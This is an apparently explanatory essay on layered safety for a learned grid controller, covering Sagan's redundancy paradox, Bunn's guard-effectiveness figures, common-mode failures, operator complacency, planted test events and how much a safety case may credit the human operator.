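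Supervising a shielded learned controller for a few hours might affect people differently. The racing experiment by Oh and colleagues cannot settle this, because its participants were driving the car and had to keep paying attention. In a closer test, operators would supervise a shielded controller for several full shifts, and the experimenters would then let a few hazards past the shield.

### Can an extra layer make a system less safe?

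After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that more guards might produce less security. He gave three reasons: common-mode errors, social shirking (people leaving the work to others) and overcompensation (people taking greater risks because they feel protected).

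He illustrated common-mode errors with aircraft engines. An extra engine makes it less likely that all of them will stop, but more likely that one will catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Suppose each engine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping on a flight and a 1 in 10 million chance of a destructive fire, and the aircraft can fly on one engine. The chance of losing the aircraft is then about 12 in 10 million with two engines, 3 in 10 million with three, and 4 in 10 million with four. A safety layer can likewise cause accidents, for example by braking hard for an obstacle that does not exist.

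Sagan's model of shirking starts with one guard who is 75 percent effective. Each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much depends on this assumption by changing it. The figures below give the chance that at least one person responds successfully:

| Guards | Each extra guard subtracts 15 points | Each multiplies effectiveness by 0.85 | Each multiplies it by 0.95 |
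|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Security collapses only under Sagan's assumption. Bunn finds that assumption less plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and he notes that no public data show which curve is right. He also says people may even become more effective in larger groups. Guards at some plants said they would probably run away because they expected to be hopelessly outnumbered, and reinforcements might persuade them to stay. An automatic layer could similarly help an operator by handling routine overloads, leaving more attention for the unusual ones.

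*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates Sagan's three mechanisms. Common-mode errors made security fall as the guard force grew, and shirking made this worse, but overcompensation did not cause a decline by itself. The simulation shows that the argument is consistent, but it is weak evidence that real systems behave this way. In an earlier version of the paper, Ghaffarzadegan assumed that each guard was more likely to be an infiltrator as the force outgrew the organisation's ability to screen it. This assumption builds much of the result into the model.

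A human operator and a shield differ from a group of guards because only the human relaxes when the other joins. The combination can therefore never miss more hazards than the shield alone. It can miss more than an attentive operator alone, though, if

s × m′ > m

where m is the operator's miss rate without the shield and m′ is the miss rate on what gets past it. An operator who used to miss 10 percent of hazards and now misses half of what gets past a shield is better off with a shield that misses 1 percent. But if the shield misses 30 percent, then 30% × 50% = 15% get through, and adding it has made the system less safe. The shields most likely to backfire are those good enough to win an operator's trust but not good enough to deserve it.

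Overcompensation could also undo the benefit of a good shield. A grid company that installs one may decide to run its lines closer to their limits, which saves money but creates more hazardous situations. The number of accidents would then rise even though the miss rate per hazard stayed the same.

### Separating the layers

Engineers can find many common causes by listing everything each layer needs in order to work, and looking for items that appear more than once. For the grid example, the list might include these:

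| Shared item | How layers could fail together | A more independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Line measurements | A false zero hides an overload from everyone | A temperature sensor on the line with its own alarm |
| Training simulator | Controller and shield both underestimate an overload | A shield based on the grid's physical equations |
| Alerts | The controller does not recognise the problem, so nobody calls the operator | An overload alarm that bypasses the controller |
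| Communication network | The operator loses both the display and the means to intervene | A second connection by another route |

The Tempe case gives some support for separate sensing. Volvo's simulations suggested that the car's own braking system, which had a separate radar, would usually have avoided the pedestrian. But Uber had switched that system off, partly because of the risk of radar interference, so a separate layer needs testing both alone and with the other layers.

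Using different methods reduces shared failures less than one might expect. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people independently write a program from the same specification, then ran every version on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. A shield based on physical equations and a neural network trained on data differ more than two programs written from one specification, but both may fail to account for the same repair crew.

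The human and automatic layers can also work on different time scales. An operator who lowers the loading limits before a storm reduces the number of hazardous situations and does not have to catch each of the shield's mistakes within minutes. The two layers can still fail together, since the operator and the controller may rely on the same wrong weather forecast.

### Keeping the operator checking

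Airports test baggage screeners as they work, to keep them alert and measure their performance. Software occasionally inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener reports it, a message explains that it was a test, and if not, the software records a miss. Screeners therefore see apparent threats much more often than passengers bring real ones, and they receive individual feedback.

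A control room could do the same by displaying a fake overload that the shield appears to have missed. The risks are greater than at an airport, where a false alarm only means a bag search. The software would have to intercept the operator's commands before they reached the real grid, and end the test immediately if a real problem appeared. Operators might also dismiss a real overload as another test, so they must be required to respond to every overload they see.

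People in the complacency experiments monitored better when the automation's reliability varied, which gives some reason to expect that planted events would improve checking. Cymek's 2018 experiments support the feedback that comes with these events. Neither set of experiments shows how well the benefit would last over months.

Logging which layer caught each hazard is an easier way to get feedback. The logs should record what the controller proposed, whether the shield blocked it, whether the operator noticed anything and what finally happened. If the shield suddenly starts blocking many more actions, the controller has probably become worse, even if no accident has occurred. However, the logs show only hazards that some layer caught or that did visible damage, so they can't be used to count the harmless ones that every layer missed.

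Simulator trials can fill part of this gap by disabling one layer at a time. With the shield off and nobody watching, engineers can count how many hazardous actions the controller proposes, which shows whether it has learned to avoid them. They can also turn the controller off to test whether operators can still run the grid. Such practice may also help correct the weaknesses it reveals. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* presents a computer model of human monitoring and lists the benefit of occasionally returning control to the operator among the well-established findings the model reproduces.

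Engineers can measure how much operators rely on the shield by presenting the same hazards to two groups, one that believes the shield is on and one that knows it is off, and comparing their miss rates. A further trial should send the same false measurement to the controller, the shield and the operator's display, because faults that affect only one layer cannot show whether a single cause would make several layers fail together.

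### What a safety case may claim for the operator

A *safety case* is the documented argument that a system is safe enough to operate. Every figure it uses for human reliability needs evidence. Process engineers often credit an operator's response to an alarm with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, and only if the alarm is independent of the equipment that failed and the operator has enough time and a clear procedure. For an operator without an independent alarm, the sceptics' rule of no credit without evidence is a sensible starting point.

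The relevant measurement is how often operators miss hazards that have already got past the shield. Tests with textbook overloads would underestimate this rate. The test events should resemble the shield's misses in simulation or incident records, and should arrive unannounced during ordinary shifts, including nights, while the operators believe that the shield is working. An operator's response should count as successful only if it was the right remedy and would have taken effect in time.

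People other than the operators' own managers should design these tests. Bunn recommends independent teams for exercises at nuclear sites because guard forces are unlikely to take seriously the idea that their own members shirk. He also acknowledges that guards know when an exercise is under way, which makes the results less realistic. Tests that plant events in a control room can avoid this problem because operators need not be told.

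Suppose ten operators each meet one planted event a month, and they miss 18 of the 120 in a year. The observed miss rate is 15 percent, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be 21 percent, and a cautious safety case would use the higher figure. It could be higher still if most of the misses came from two or three people. If a fifth of the shield's misses also blind the operator, and the planted events did not include such faults, the formula gives

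1% × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.21) ≈ 0.37%

The operator then reduces the risk by a factor of 2.7 instead of 10. The estimate of one fifth is the least certain number in this calculation, because common-cause failures are rare and planted events on a correctly working display cannot reveal them. Engineers have to estimate this fraction from shared components, past incidents and simulated faults, and should show how the result changes if their estimate is wrong. If the fraction is a half, the operator reduces the risk by a factor of only 1.7.

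The measured figure also stops being valid if the company ends the tests, because it applies to operators who regularly encounter planted events and receive feedback. A major update to the controller or the shield invalidates it too, because the hazards that get through may then be of a kind the operators have never seen.
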